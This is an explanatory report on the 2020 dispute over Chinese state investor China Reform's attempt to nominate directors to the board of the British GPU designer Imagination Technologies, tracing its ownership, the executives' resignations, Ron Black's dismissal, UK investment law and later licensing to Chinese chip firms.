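# The 2020 dispute over Chinese state influence on the board of Imagination Technologies

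## Who owned Imagination Technologies, and why did it matter?

Imagination Technologies, a British company founded in 1985, designs graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once and are used for both graphics and artificial intelligence. The private equity firm Canyon Bridge bought it in November 2017 through a fund whose leading backer was China Reform Holdings, a Chinese state-owned investor. In April 2020, China Reform tried to put four directors of its choosing on Imagination's board. The dispute that followed was partly about who really owned the company, which was not obvious because at least four companies and funds stood between Imagination and China Reform.

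### What Imagination sells

Imagination sells chip IP, meaning designs for parts of a chip, and does not make chips itself. Its customers combine those designs with others into the single piece of silicon that runs a phone or a television. They pay licence fees, and royalties on the products that contain the designs. By April 2020 they had shipped more than 11 billion chips containing Imagination's designs, according to a letter to the Prime Minister from the chairs of the Foreign Affairs Committee (2020) and three other House of Commons committees. The chairs listed Apple, Samsung, MediaTek and LG among the customers.

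Imagination is small for a company with that reach. In 2020 it had about 850 staff, more than 700 of them in research and development. It spent $73 million on that work in 2019, equal to 84% of its revenue. These figures come from a factsheet that Canyon Bridge's three partners, Bingham, Kao and Kuo (2020), sent to Parliament.

Much of the public evidence about the company comes from the Foreign Affairs Committee's hearing of 5 May 2020, *The FCO's role in blocking foreign asset stripping in the UK* (2020). Sir Hossein Yassaie, Imagination's chief executive until 2016, told the MPs that only a few teams in the world could do this kind of design, including Imagination and its British rival Arm. Ray Bingham, a Canyon Bridge partner and by then Imagination's acting chief executive, agreed that the work was difficult and said that many companies, some of them in China, had tried it and most had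 struggled. Owning a licence does not help much, because the licensee gets a packaged design that it can use but can hardly modify or improve. A technology transfer gives it the knowledge to do both.

Both men had reasons to stress how rare the skill was. Yassaie had run the company, and Bingham was answering worries that Chinese customers would copy its designs. But their point still matters, because a buyer of Imagination mostly gets a team of engineers and their knowledge, which can be transferred abroad without moving a factory.

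The security worry arises because the chips have become so flexible. Yassaie told the Foreign Affairs Committee that GPUs were once not programmable but now run AI, and that driverless-car technology could also be used for military targeting. Bingham answered that Imagination designed for consumer products. He accepted that its engineers could develop technology for harmful uses, but thought this would usually take vast amounts of money and time.

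### The loss of Apple and the sale

Apple was Imagination's largest customer and could afford to build its own GPU team. On 3 April 2017, Imagination announced that Apple expected to stop paying it royalties on new products from 2018 or early 2019. Imagination disputed this and complained that Apple had shared nothing that would let it check the claim. Bingham later said the company eventually lost about half of its revenue for a time.

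The sale followed within months, in steps that Imagination Technologies (2017) described in the offer announcement. In May 2017 the board put two smaller businesses up for sale, MIPS (general-purpose processors) and Ensigma (wireless connectivity). In June, after several parties had shown interest, it offered the whole company. On 22 September it recommended a bid from Canyon Bridge of 182 pence a share, about £550 million in all and 41.6% above that day's share price. MIPS went separately to an affiliate of Tallwood Venture Capital for $65 million, and the Canyon Bridge deal depended on that sale. Shareholders gave 99.62% approval, according to Canyon Bridge (2017), and the shares left the London Stock Exchange on 3 November.

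### The Lattice decision

Nine days before Canyon Bridge offered to buy Imagination, President Donald Trump blocked the fund's agreed $1.3 billion purchase of Lattice Semiconductor, an American chip company. Lattice makes field-programmable gate arrays, chips that customers can reconfigure after manufacture. The US military was among its customers, although the company had reportedly "largely exited" defence work by then, according to Cooley's *M&A Lessons Learned from the Blocked Chinese Acquisition of Lattice Semiconductor* (2017). The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign takeovers for security risks, referred the case to the President because it could not agree with the two companies on measures to reduce the risk, as Lattice Semiconductor (2017) explained when it ended the deal.

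The legal test was not a demanding one. In the White House's *Order Regarding the Proposed Acquisition of Lattice Semiconductor Corporation* (2017), Trump found "credible evidence" that the buyers, once in control of Lattice, might act in a way that threatened national security. He did not find that any of them had done so. The White House's *Statement from the Press Secretary on President Donald J. Trump's Decision* gave four grounds:

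- the possible transfer of intellectual property to the foreign buyer
- the Chinese government's role in supporting the deal
- the importance to the US government of a secure chip supply chain
- the government's own use of Lattice products

Trump's order named the buyers, including Canyon Bridge Fund I, its limited partner Yitai Capital of Hong Kong, and Yitai's Chinese parent, China Venture Capital Fund Corporation (CVCF). Canyon Bridge Fund I was also behind the bid for Imagination. The offer announcement disclosed the failed Lattice deal and described Yitai, which had committed about $1.5 billion to the fund, as "a Chinese state-owned enterprise".

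The outcome differed partly because British powers to block foreign takeovers were weaker than American ones. Bingham told Yoshida (2017), in *Q&A*, that he did not expect CFIUS to review the purchase of a British company, though he added, "You never know." Breakingviews' *UK's inward M&A muddle comes home to roost* (2020) adds that British authorities were keen on foreign investment at the time and that Imagination's value had slumped without Apple.

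### What Canyon Bridge promised in 2017

In the offer announcement, Canyon Bridge's bidding company said it intended to keep Imagination's UK headquarters and invest in its British research and development. It also said it had no plans to change the employment of staff or management, or to move the main places of business.

These are statements of intention. British takeover rules also allowed a buyer to make a stronger commitment called a post-offer undertaking, which is legally binding for a stated period and enforced by the Takeover Panel. Akin Gump's *Attempted Imagination Coup Triggers UK Push for More National Security Blocking Powers* (2020) describes how these undertakings work. There is no sign that Canyon Bridge gave one, and Breakingviews concluded in April 2020 that the deal did not appear to impose any formal constraints on the new owner.

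Bingham told MPs that in 2017, when Canyon Bridge dealt with the Secretary of State Karen Bradley, it had committed to the government to keep the headquarters and workforce in the UK, and to keep the UK as the driving force behind the technology. An MP asked whether he would turn such commitments into a legal undertaking, and he replied that this was something "we could consider", which suggests that no binding undertaking existed. A month earlier the committee's chair, Tugendhat (2020), had asked him in writing what assurances Canyon Bridge and China Reform gave at the time of the takeover. Bingham and colleagues listed none in their reply. They wrote that the company had about 550 UK staff, as in late 2017, that the takeover had caused no redundancy programme, and that the company had received $50 million in interest-free loans. By Canyon Bridge's own figures, it had kept its word on headquarters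 and staff up to the spring of 2020.

Several accounts say that Canyon Bridge also promised to stay under US law, and treat its later move to the Cayman Islands as a breach. The evidence for this promise is thin. In April 2020 Reuters' *David Davis MP urges the Government to prevent the removal* reported that Theresa May's government had approved the sale on the basis that Canyon Bridge would be subject to US law, but gave no source. *Imagination is off the hook* describes this as an assurance from Canyon Bridge itself. Peddie, in *Imagination under UK government scrutiny*, wrote that the firm had "violated the deal".

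Akin Gump cited the committee chairs' letter of 3 April 2020, but the published letter does not mention US law as a condition of the sale. The chairs wrote that they had "been informed" of assurances in 2017 that the new owner was an American firm outside the control of the Chinese government, with China Reform as a passive investor. In their account, the government gave these assurances to Imagination, rather than receiving them from Canyon Bridge. Someone may have restated "an American firm" as "subject to US law", or Reuters may have had a good source that it did not name. Nobody has produced a text of the promise.

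A spokesman confirmed to Reuters that Canyon Bridge had moved from the United States to the Cayman Islands, but the date of the move is less clear. Peddie places it after the Lattice decision. However, Trump's order already listed one Cayman company in the bidding structure, and the Imagination offer nine days later still gave the fund's headquarters as Palo Alto, California.

### Who held what

A private equity fund of this kind has two types of partner. The general partner manages the fund and makes its decisions, including what to buy and whom to appoint. The limited partners supply the money and formally have no say in how the fund or its companies are run. In this case, the split between them was very lopsided.

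At the May 2020 hearing, Tom Tugendhat asked Bingham how much of the fund China Reform had provided, and Bingham incorrectly answered "99%." Tugendhat built much of his questioning on that number, asking how an investor with 99% could have only limited influence. Imagination later wrote to the Foreign Affairs Committee to correct the figure, and the committee printed the correction as a footnote to the transcript. The correction gives the following chain of ownership.

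| Entity | Who held it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The Canyon Bridge fund that owned Imagination | Canyon Bridge Capital Partners (general partner) | 1% |
| | Yitai Capital (limited partner) | 99% |
| Yitai Capital | CVCF | 100% |
| CVCF | China Reform | 35.29% |
| | China Pacific Insurance, CCB Capital Management, CCB Trust and Shenzhen Investment Holding, together | 64.71% |

Multiplying the stakes at each step (99% × 100% × 35.29%) gives China Reform an indirect share of the fund of about 34.9%, which Imagination rounded to 35%. The other four investors together held about 64% by the same route, but the footnote does not list their individual shares.

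The footnote also doesn't identify which of the four were state-owned. Two have the initials of China Construction Bank, one of China's large state-controlled banks, in their names. In 2017 the White House described CVCF as "owned by Chinese state-owned entities", which would include all of its shareholders, provided they were the same ones in 2020.

The correction cuts China Reform's own stake by almost two thirds, but it still leaves 99% of the fund with Yitai, which Imagination itself had called a state-owned enterprise. China Reform was also the largest of CVCF's five shareholders, and Bloomberg's *U.K. Chip Designer Seeks to Appease Lawmakers About China Ties* reported, citing regulatory filings, that the Chinese venture fund behind Canyon Bridge had a state-owned sponsor, China Reform Fund Management.

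Another common error in 2020 was to say that China Reform owned Canyon Bridge, as Tugendhat, Akin Gump and Peddie all did. According to Bingham, the firm belonged to its three partners and China Reform owned none of it. China Reform's money was in the fund that the firm managed. The ownership figures alone cannot show whether that distinction kept China Reform out of Imagination's decisions.

### The partners and the chief executive

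The three partners were Bingham, John Kao and Peter Kuo. Bingham had been chief executive of the chip-design software company Cadence and a director of Oracle. Kao, a lawyer, had spent 20 years at the firm Jones Day and headed its Beijing office. Kuo was a technology banker, formerly at Lazard, with long experience of Chinese deals. Canyon Bridge's *Leadership* gives their biographies.

In December 2018 Imagination named Ron Black, an American, as its next chief executive, and he took over around the start of 2019. He had led Rambus, another chip-licensing company, until it dismissed him in June 2018. Rambus said the conduct behind his dismissal was unrelated to its operations or finances, bit-tech (2018) reported. Bingham, who had worked with Black before, praised his leadership when announcing the appointment. By early 2020 Imagination's board consisted of Black and the three partners,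 according to Design & Reuse's *Does China Have Imagination?*.

Black made it a priority to win Apple back. In January 2020 Imagination and Apple signed a new multi-year agreement that gave Apple access to a wider range of Imagination's designs in return for licence fees, according to Datenna (2022). Bingham told MPs that Black had done this "in a masterful way", although Imagination was still making a loss.

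## What happened in April 2020?

### The nominations

China Reform began asking for a closer role at Imagination in autumn 2019. Bingham told the Foreign Affairs Committee that the investor thought it could help more in China if it were "closer to the action" and to the board. Months of talks followed about what the role might be and who might fill it. By the start of April 2020, China Reform had proposed four candidates, and Imagination had called an emergency board meeting for Tuesday 7 April.

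Nobody named the four at the hearing in May, and the MPs did not name them in their letters. Press reports, including one in Design & Reuse, generally linked all four to China Reform. John Rayfield, Imagination's chief technical officer, told MPs that this link was all he knew about them. Bingham said that only three came from the China Reform group, and that they had previously worked at Western firms such as Goldman Sachs. He said the fourth was an Australian from outside the group. But he also said that China Reform had suggested the names, which makes his correction less significant.

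Four seats might not have meant control. The board had four members, Black and the three Canyon Bridge partners, so if everyone had stayed, the newcomers would have held half of eight seats. But Black was threatening to resign. If he had left the board as well as his job, the four newcomers could have outvoted the three partners, provided the Australian voted with the other newcomers.

The company's stated reasons varied. At the hearing, Bingham talked mostly about growth in China. In an earlier letter to the committee, which Bloomberg quoted, he wrote that new directors would add financial and technical expertise and "improve scrutiny of executive decision making". Such scrutiny would have meant closer supervision of Black and his team.

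### The week of the board meeting

On Friday 3 April Tom Tugendhat, then chair of the Foreign Affairs Committee, and the chairs of three other Commons committees wrote to the Prime Minister, Boris Johnson. They asked the government to find out what the proposed board planned to do with the company, and to have the intelligence agency GCHQ assess the security implications. They also wanted ministers to ask the Americans what they knew about China Reform, and to tell Parliament whether they were considering using their legal powers.

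City AM's *Imagination Technologies boss poised to quit over China Reform raid* reported that David Davis, a Conservative MP and former Brexit secretary, had appealed to the Culture Secretary, Oliver Dowden, whose department also covered digital industries. It also cited Sky News sources who expected Black and several colleagues to leave within days if the nominations went through. Dowden wrote to Imagination demanding a meeting with Bingham, according to Jon Peddie Research's *Predatory investors make a grab for Imagination Technologies IP*.

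The executives resigned before the vote. Rayfield told MPs that he resigned on Monday 6 April. In its March 2026 decision on Black's compensation, a panel of the Employment Tribunals (2026) found that Black had co-ordinated resignations by members of the management team that day. Black also resigned, and press reports identified the chief product officer, Steve Evans, as the third executive to do so. Black later said, in evidence for the Business and Trade Committee's *China and the UK economy* (2026), that he had resigned to block the takeover.

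The board meeting planned for 7 April did not go ahead. That day the Foreign Affairs Committee opened an inquiry into the Foreign Office's role in preventing asset stripping, and Tugendhat (2020) wrote to Black about the meeting, which he still thought was "imminent". By 8 April Tugendhat had heard that Imagination had postponed it. On 13 April the three partners told the committee that the board changes "are no longer taking place".

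### Black's return and removal

For a day or two, Black seemed to have won. Bingham, speaking for the directors, agreed orally that Black could withdraw his resignation. The directors told staff that it was "business as usual" and issued a press release. The Employment Tribunals panel thought this had closed the matter of what Black had done.

But he had nothing in writing, so he asked for written confirmation on 7 and 8 April. The panel found that over those two days the three partners came to see a chance to reconsider. They thought he had been disloyal and had acted against the company's interests.

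Some MPs apparently saw the danger of Chinese state influence on the board. On 9 April, Tugendhat wrote to Dowden for the Foreign Affairs Committee, asking whether Black's replacement, if encouraged by China Reform, would legally count as a change of control. The next day, Bingham telephoned Black and dismissed him.

According to the Employment Tribunals panel, Bingham's only explanation was that ending Black's employment immediately was in the company's best interests. Black recorded the call. The company had held no investigation or hearing, and when Black tried to appeal, Bingham told him that he was too late and that there was no procedure to follow. The panel later held that Black's whistleblowing was the main reason for the dismissal.

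Publicly, the company thanked Black for his service, CDRinfo reported. In its statement, it also committed to increasing investment in the UK, according to Design & Reuse. Some outlets wrote that he had stepped down, which was true of 6 April but not of 10 April.

Bingham, already Imagination's executive chairman, took over as interim chief executive. Black's removal left the three Canyon Bridge partners as the only directors.

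The change also affected what Parliament learned. On 8 April Tugendhat had sent Black a second set of questions, asking whether Canyon Bridge or China Reform had tried to stall or redirect any development programmes, and whether either was trying to influence what the company told the Foreign Affairs Committee. Five days later the partners replied to the committee in Black's place, describing him as the former chief executive. They did not answer either question, but wrote that dropping the board changes had dealt with many of Tugendhat's points, and attached their factsheet about jobs and investment.

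### What became of Rayfield and Evans

News of the other two resignations came out about a week after they happened, when Sky News reported them and outlets such as TechNode picked up the story (*Chipmaker executives quit ahead of Chinese takeover*, 2020). From the start, it was unclear whether the two men had left. Clarke, in *Imagination’s senior executives quit over potential Chinese coup*, noted that the company's website still listed both in their jobs. He also relayed Sky's report that both would reconsider if the takeover did not go ahead. On 30 April, Dahad (2020), in *Is IPO in China Imagination's Only Possible Exit Path?*, described them as current managers who had threatened to resign.

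Rayfield clarified his position at the Foreign Affairs Committee hearing on 5 May, saying that he had resigned, was working out six months' notice and was still running the engineering team. His notice would have ended in early October 2020.

What happened to Evans is less certain. Yassaie told the same hearing that Black and the "two executives who objected" were still not at the company. He was wrong about Rayfield, who was in the same session and still worked there, so his remark is weak evidence about Evans. If Evans did resign on 6 April, he too may have been working out his notice, or may have changed his mind.

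The press also disagreed about who wrote the most quoted line, a refusal to work for a company "effectively controlled by the Chinese government". Clarke attributed it to Evans. City AM's *China ‘using Covid cover’ to seize control of Imagination Technologies* did the same and added that Sky News had seen his resignation letter. Tyson (2020), in *Top Imagination Tech execs quit over China influence*, attributed it to Rayfield. All three relied on Sky. Tyson also wrote that the two men left a couple of days after Black, which does not fit Rayfield's own date, so he probably mixed up the names and Evans is the likelier author.

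Rayfield gave MPs a commercial reason. He thought Imagination would struggle to sell its designs around the world with the new directors in place, especially in the United States, and he no longer believed the company could succeed. This is plausible, because Bingham told the same hearing that about 80% of revenue came from the West and accepted that customers' possible reaction was one reason to drop the candidates.

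This may not be all of Rayfield's reasoning, though. He was still an employee, with a duty of confidentiality, and his acting chief executive was a witness at the same remote hearing. When an MP asked whether the Chinese government had any influence over Imagination, he declined to comment.

### Why the nominations failed

Bingham told the Foreign Affairs Committee that advice from managers, employees, lawyers, political advisers and Dowden's office had persuaded the partners to drop the candidates. When Meg Hillier, chair of the Public Accounts Committee, suggested that Dowden's intervention had led to the decision, he would not say that it had.

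Tugendhat's simpler explanation was that China Reform had backed down about 24 hours before the meeting, once the plan was public and the government had objected. Bingham replied that he did not know whether that was correct.

The timing partly supports Tugendhat. Bingham accepted that people inside and outside the company had raised concerns before the story leaked, yet the meeting remained scheduled. If private advice had been enough, the partners could have dropped the plan earlier and avoided a confrontation with four select committees.

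It is not certain that politicians made China Reform back down. Tugendhat himself estimated that it did so on about 6 April, the day the executives resigned. Jon Peddie Research credited the government, while eeNews Analog's headline, *Management threat stalls China’s Imagination coup*, credited managers. Rayfield was asked twice whether his resignation and the withdrawal were connected, and said that too much had happened at once to tell. The board had good reason to retreat even without a letter from a minister, because it faced losing its chief executive, technical chief and product chief.

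Bingham's evidence was also unclear about who made the decision. He first said the partners had made it, and offered this as proof that they were "fully in charge and are independent of China Reform". Later he said that China Reform had been "very gracious" in withdrawing the nominations and had "agreed to stand down". Both accounts can be true if the partners said no and China Reform, their investor, accepted it. But the episode would then be weaker proof of independence than he claimed, because it doesn't show what the partners would have done if China Reform had insisted.

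### What ministers could do in law

Dowden's letter carried weight, but he had little legal power behind it. Breakingviews judged at the time that politicians had "limited grounds to intervene".

The relevant law in April 2020 was the Enterprise Act 2002, which deals mainly with competition. It allowed a minister to intervene in a merger on national security grounds only if one business gained control of another, or at least material influence over its policy. Normally, the target also had to have a UK turnover above £70 million, or the deal had to create or increase a 25% share of supply in the UK. In 2018 the government cut the turnover threshold to £1 million for a few sensitive fields, including parts of computer hardware.

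The Act also normally gave ministers four months to intervene, starting when a deal was completed or when its main facts became public, whichever was later. Canyon Bridge had bought Imagination openly in November 2017, so the deadline for challenging that purchase passed in March 2018.

The nominations were different, because an investor that moves from influencing a company's policy to controlling it can create a new merger under the Act, with a new deadline. Tugendhat evidently had this in mind when he wrote to Dowden for the Foreign Affairs Committee on 9 April. He asked whether appointing the four directors would be a change of control, and whether Imagination met the size tests. He also asked whether moving patents abroad would contradict the 2017 assurances and allow the government to revisit its permission. This last idea looks weak, since the 2017 deal does not seem to have carried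 any formal conditions.

Nobody tested these arguments, because China Reform's candidates were gone by then and Dowden issued no intervention notice. Bingham told the Foreign Affairs Committee that Imagination's own lawyers had found no clear rule, but had advised the company that it "probably should" report the new directors to the government.

The government got voluntary promises. Bingham said he had agreed to consult Dowden's office about appointing any new independent directors and a permanent chief executive. City AM reported that Yassaie urged ministers to have Black reinstated and that Davis suggested finding a Western buyer, but ministers had no obvious power to force either.

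Dowden's answer to the gap was a National Security and Investment Bill, which he told Davis would give the government "further powers to scrutinise foreign transactions", according to The Register (2020). Parliament passed the bill in 2021, and the new regime started in January 2022. Ministers can now call in a deal for review up to five years after it happens, and their powers cover purchases of material influence over a company and of assets such as intellectual property.

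The National Security and Investment Act 2021 does not apply to anything that happened before 12 November 2020, the day after the government introduced the Bill. It therefore covers neither the purchase of Imagination nor the attempt to change its board.

If China Reform bought rights today that gave it material influence over Imagination, ministers could call in the deal under the National Security and Investment Act 2021. It is less certain that they could do so if Canyon Bridge appointed China Reform's candidates as directors. The Act applies when someone acquires a right or interest in a company, and an owner can appoint directors without transferring either.

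### Black's warnings

Black told the Business and Trade Committee in May 2026 that the newer rules were "quite good" and that the real question was whether anyone followed them up. As an example, he said that during the attempted takeover he had gone to his local MP, to an MP known as a China hawk and to GCHQ, and had resigned only after none of them did anything.

Black did not name the MPs or give dates, and no other source confirms the three approaches. Some events at the time do not fit easily with his account. The four committee chairs had written to the Prime Minister three days before Black resigned, and somebody had told them about the coming board meeting. ITPro's *GCHQ and NCSC alerted over Imagination Technologies Chinese takeover* reported in the same week that GCHQ and its National Cyber Security Centre were following the case. Black may still be right that the people he approached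 did nothing, since an agency can follow a case without acting on it or telling the person who raised the alarm.

On 7 April 2020, Tugendhat asked Black in writing what he had done to alert the government and what response he had received. Tugendhat asked again about Black's conversations with the government at the Foreign Affairs Committee hearing in May, and Black said his contract with Imagination prevented him from answering. Bingham first said he would be happy for Black to speak. But when Black asked whether this released him from his contract, Bingham said he did not have the authority to do that without the board.

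## Did China Reform control the company and want its technology moved to China?

### The argument about control

Formally, China Reform had no power over Imagination. Bingham told the Foreign Affairs Committee on 5 May 2020 that the fund's limited partners had "no say in the company's governance" or in the choice of managers and directors. The three Canyon Bridge partners held that power. In a letter published before the hearing, he wrote that China Reform had "no control over the company", as Bloomberg reported.

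His main evidence was the withdrawal of the four nominations, but this is weaker evidence than he suggested because China Reform had agreed to stand down. He also said his meetings with China Reform were almost entirely about financial results and staffing. He said it had made useful introductions in China, but he knew of no case in which it had made a decision that belonged to managers or the board.

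Tom Tugendhat thought the legal position mattered less than the money. He contrasted China Reform, which supplied nearly all of the fund's money, with an ordinary saver in a pension fund, whose share is too small to bring any influence. Bingham also told the MPs that Imagination made up about 95% of the value of Canyon Bridge's investments. The firm's only other holding was a small stake in a start-up. Tugendhat said this arrangement would make Canyon Bridge a useful "cut-out", meaning a go-between that hides who is really in charge. Bingham said he did not know the phrase.

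Part of Tugendhat's case rested on Bingham's mistaken figure of 99%. China Reform's indirect share of the money was about 35%. But Canyon Bridge still depended on a single limited partner, Yitai, and Bingham himself said that China Reform led the Chinese investors. The correction therefore weakens the claim that China Reform alone could dictate to Canyon Bridge, but has little effect on the claim that Canyon Bridge could not easily risk upsetting its Chinese backers.

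Bingham accepted that China Reform probably had a louder voice than others, and said he would consult it, along with managers and the government, about Imagination's next chief executive. But he denied that its influence determined any decisions.

### The management fees

Ron Black described how China Reform could have controlled the company. Private equity managers usually earn an annual fee of about 2% of the money investors have committed, plus about 20% of the profits. Black told the Business and Trade Committee in May 2026 that the annual fee on a $1 billion fund would be roughly $20 million. He was using the industry's usual rates and did not claim to know Canyon Bridge's.

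In an ordinary fund, many investors pay the management fees, so no single one can cut off the managers' income. Canyon Bridge had only one significant investor, and according to Black, the Chinese side would "just turn off the management fees" when it wanted something different.

If he is right, China Reform could pressure the three partners without a vote or a board seat. That would help explain why the partners spent months discussing nominations they had the legal right to refuse.

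The claim is hard to check, however. Black gave no dates or amounts and did not say which decisions changed when the money stopped. He said the information had come out through his lawsuit, but no witness from Imagination or Canyon Bridge was on the panel to answer him. The fund's payment records would probably show whether the claim is true.

Black's broader complaint about Chinese control does date from the time of the dispute. In 2020 Bloomberg, citing Sky News, reported that he had been in a standoff with Canyon Bridge over a proposal to increase Chinese control of the board. He has since said that, before he joined, a partner he had known for 20 years assured him China Reform was a passive investor.

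The best independent evidence comes from the tribunal that heard his case, which found that pressure from China Reform was one reason Bingham joined the other partners in dismissing him. That finding casts doubt on Bingham's assurance that China Reform stayed out of management decisions. It shows that China Reform influenced one very important decision, but not that it ran the company.

### The meeting in the Beijing teahouse

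Black's account of a private meeting in Beijing is the most serious evidence of what China Reform wanted from Imagination. Influence over the company would not show the investor's aims.

Black told the Business and Trade Committee that China Reform arranged to meet him in a teahouse late on a Sunday night, without Canyon Bridge. He found the arrangement itself strange because, in his experience, a chief executive saw the limited partners about once a year, with the fund's managers present, for a short presentation and drinks.

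Black said that China Reform asked him to work for it directly. He said the job was to transfer Imagination's technology and its British engineers' knowledge to engineers in China, and then lay off the British engineers. Black said he refused because of the national security implications, even though China Reform told him he would make a lot of money.

This would have been an odd request from an investor that only wanted a good return. Imagination earned about 80% of its revenue in the West, and its value lay mostly in the team that Black says he was asked to dismantle. The request would make more sense from an investor that wanted China to have its own GPU designers. So if the meeting happened as Black describes, China Reform had aims beyond profit.

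Bingham's evidence does not directly contradict Black's. Bingham told MPs that his own dealings with China Reform had been purely commercial, but by Black's account Bingham was not at the teahouse meeting. Black's failure to mention the meeting in 2020 does not count against him either. When an MP asked him that year whether he knew of any efforts by Canyon Bridge to move Imagination's activities to China, he replied that his contract prevented him from answering.

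However, Black gave the committee no date for the meeting and did not name anyone who attended. He was also a former chief executive who had spent years in litigation against the company.

Black said he had testified about the meeting in his tribunal case, but it is not established whether the tribunal believed him. The Employment Tribunal's *Dr Ron Black v Imagination Technologies Group Limited and Others* (2026), the March decision on his compensation, never mentions the teahouse. The panel accepted evidence from Black as "unchallenged" because the company chose not to cross-examine him, but only at the compensation hearing. Any finding about the meeting would be in the earlier judgment on liability, dated 5 December 2024. Without such a finding, the evidence for the request to move the engineers' knowledge to China is Black's own account.

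### What Canyon Bridge said about staying in Britain

In public, Canyon Bridge and Imagination said the opposite of what Black alleges. They gave assurances on four occasions in the spring of 2020.

The first was the factsheet that Bingham and colleagues sent to Parliament on 13 April. Four days later, Canyon Bridge held a conference call with Oliver Dowden. A source told Reuters (2020) that the firm had promised to keep the headquarters in the UK and to keep talking to the government about board appointments. A Canyon Bridge spokesman then confirmed to Sandle and Faulconbridge that the headquarters would stay in the UK, but he described the future talks as being about the "senior management team".

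Imagination sent further evidence dated 30 April, which MPs published on 1 May, according to UK Parliament's *The FCDO's role in blocking foreign asset stripping in the UK*. Much of what Bloomberg reported from the company's letters just before the hearing apparently came from this evidence. The last evidence came from Bingham, who appeared on 5 May.

The statements were not equally firm.

| Statement | Source | How firm it was |
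|---|---|---|
| Most employees will stay in the UK | Bingham and colleagues, 13 April | A commitment, but only while Canyon Bridge owns the company |
| Strategy will continue to come from the UK | Bingham and colleagues, 13 April | A flat statement with no time limit |
| Senior managers will work from the UK | Bingham and colleagues, 13 April | A prediction for "the foreseeable future" |
| The headquarters will stay in the UK | Sandle and Faulconbridge, on the 17 April call | A commitment to a minister, with no known legal force |
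| The headquarters will stay in the UK if the company lists its shares | Bloomberg, on the company's letters | A plan |
| Core research does not take place in China | Foreign Affairs Committee, 5 May | A description of the present, which Bingham said could change |

Even under the commitment to keep a majority of jobs in the UK, Imagination could have moved more than 120 British jobs abroad. About 550 of its 850 or so employees were in the UK, and a bare majority would be 426. The commitment also did not specify which jobs would stay, although a few dozen senior designers might matter more to a rival than several hundred other staff.

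Bingham told the Foreign Affairs Committee that moving the company's engineering elsewhere was "unthinkable", because its assets were its engineers and more than two thirds of them were in the UK. But earlier in the hearing he had said that Imagination was building up its customer support and engineering in China. He said core research was not part of this, "though I suppose it could be at some point" under a plan that Black had been developing. Rayfield confirmed plans for more engineers in both countries.

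These answers are compatible if Imagination meant to add a research team in China and keep the British one. A new team would still have to learn the work, most likely from the engineers in Britain. Bingham also attributed the plan to Black, which fits poorly with Black's account, but growing a Chinese office to win customers is very different from replacing the British staff.

Bingham was willing to consider a legal undertaking to stay in the UK but did not commit to one, and Canyon Bridge did not intend to own Imagination forever. Bloomberg reported that Canyon Bridge was considering an eventual share listing in London, New York or Shanghai. Canyon Bridge had limited its promise to its own period of ownership, so the promise would not have bound a new owner.

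Imagination also argued in its letters that moving its intellectual property to another country would be expensive and pointless, because it could already license its designs all over the world. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone would move the patents. It is less reassuring about the engineers' knowledge, which can reach China even if every patent stays in Hertfordshire.

### How a licence can turn into a transfer

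Bingham told the Foreign Affairs Committee that Imagination had not transferred technology to secure access to the Chinese market. He added that in his industry, transferring technology "is simply done by licensing technology" to customers. This blurred the distinction the MPs cared about, between licensing technology and transferring it.

Black explained at the same hearing how a company can get from one to the other. He said he was speaking generally and not about Imagination. The process has four steps:

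1. The company sells the customer a licence, which gives it the legal right to use the packaged design.
2. The customer asks for help with the source code, the editable form in which engineers write the design. The company provides it under a separate deal, for more money.
3. The customer's engineers do not understand the code well enough to work on it, so the customer pays for training as well.
4. Employees who know critical parts of the design go to work for the customer. The law may forbid them to use what they know, but a former employer will struggle to find out whether they do.

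After a series of deals, the customer can develop the design itself, although no one has signed a contract called a technology transfer. Source code and training also have an ordinary use, which is to help a customer finish a product. Black therefore argued that managers and regulators need to consider the purpose of the whole series as well as whether each deal follows the rules.

In 2026 he gave the Business and Trade Committee a variation with three companies. One sells a customer a licence for a consumer GPU. Its partner sells the same customer design services and shows it how to adapt the GPU for military surveillance and targeting. Both sales could be legal, but together they would give the customer a military chip.

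The United States can treat the release of controlled technology to certain foreign nationals as an export even if it happens inside one country. Aline Doussin, a trade lawyer at Hogan Lovells, told the committee that British rules would not necessarily cover such a release. The difference could matter for the training and staff moves in Black's example, which may transfer knowledge without anything crossing a border.

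None of this shows that Imagination had moved its technology to China by 2020. Sir Hossein Yassaie, a critic of the new management, told the Foreign Affairs Committee that there had probably been no transfer up to then, "but who knows about the future?" Rayfield agreed that the company was being careful and said there was no malicious intent "at this time", a phrase that an MP noticed he had used twice.

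### The licences to Moore Threads and Biren

Imagination later licensed designs to Moore Threads and Biren, two Chinese companies that develop their own GPUs. In October 2023, the US Commerce Department put both on its Entity List, which restricts exports to them.

The licences alone did not break the assurances of 2020. Canyon Bridge had never promised to avoid Chinese chip designers, and Bingham had openly said he wanted more business in China. But these customers make the assurances look less complete. Bingham had reassured MPs by saying that Imagination's licences were for things like phones, tablets and games. A company building its own GPUs has much more use for source code and training than a phone maker does.

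The research group UK-China Transparency alleges that Imagination went beyond licensing its designs and passed on the knowledge behind them. Imagination denies wrongdoing. Black told the Business and Trade Committee that the group's Sam Dunning had found people who took part in a "full transfer of the technology and the knowledge" soon after Black's dismissal. His account was secondhand, and he did not tell the MPs who these people were or what they had handed over.

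The contracts and the records of what Imagination delivered would help decide between the allegation and the denial. They could show whether the customers received editable source code, and whether British engineers trained them to change it or only to fit the design into a chip.

UK-China Transparency asked the Employment Tribunal for documents from Black's case, but the tribunal refused. In May 2026 a judge declined to reconsider that decision in *Dr Ron Black v Imagination Technologies Group Limited Others* (2026). The judge accepted that the original decision had wrongly said UK-China Transparency had not narrowed its request. But the organisation had not shown how the documents would help the public understand the tribunal's work, and wanted them for its research into the Chinese government. The judge did not rule on whether a transfer had taken place, so the refusal is not evidence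 for either side.

### Imagination in late 2026

Canyon Bridge still owns Imagination, which is still based in Kings Langley, Hertfordshire, according to *Imagination Technologies warns of 'material uncertainty' over future* (Ingham, 2026). The promise about the headquarters has therefore held for more than six years. Canyon Bridge tried to sell the company but gave up, blaming poor market conditions, and Imagination says it is not actively considering a sale.

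China has not become its main market either. It provides about 18% of revenue, compared with about 31% from the United States.

However, the company has been short of money. Ingham reports that revenue fell by 39.7% in 2025, to $65.1 million, mainly because a long relationship with a customer, thought to be Apple, ended. In its accounts, Imagination said it did not have enough cash to meet the conditions of its financing from Fortress, an American investment firm that provided a $100 million convertible loan in 2024. It has since said that trading and its cash position have improved a lot.

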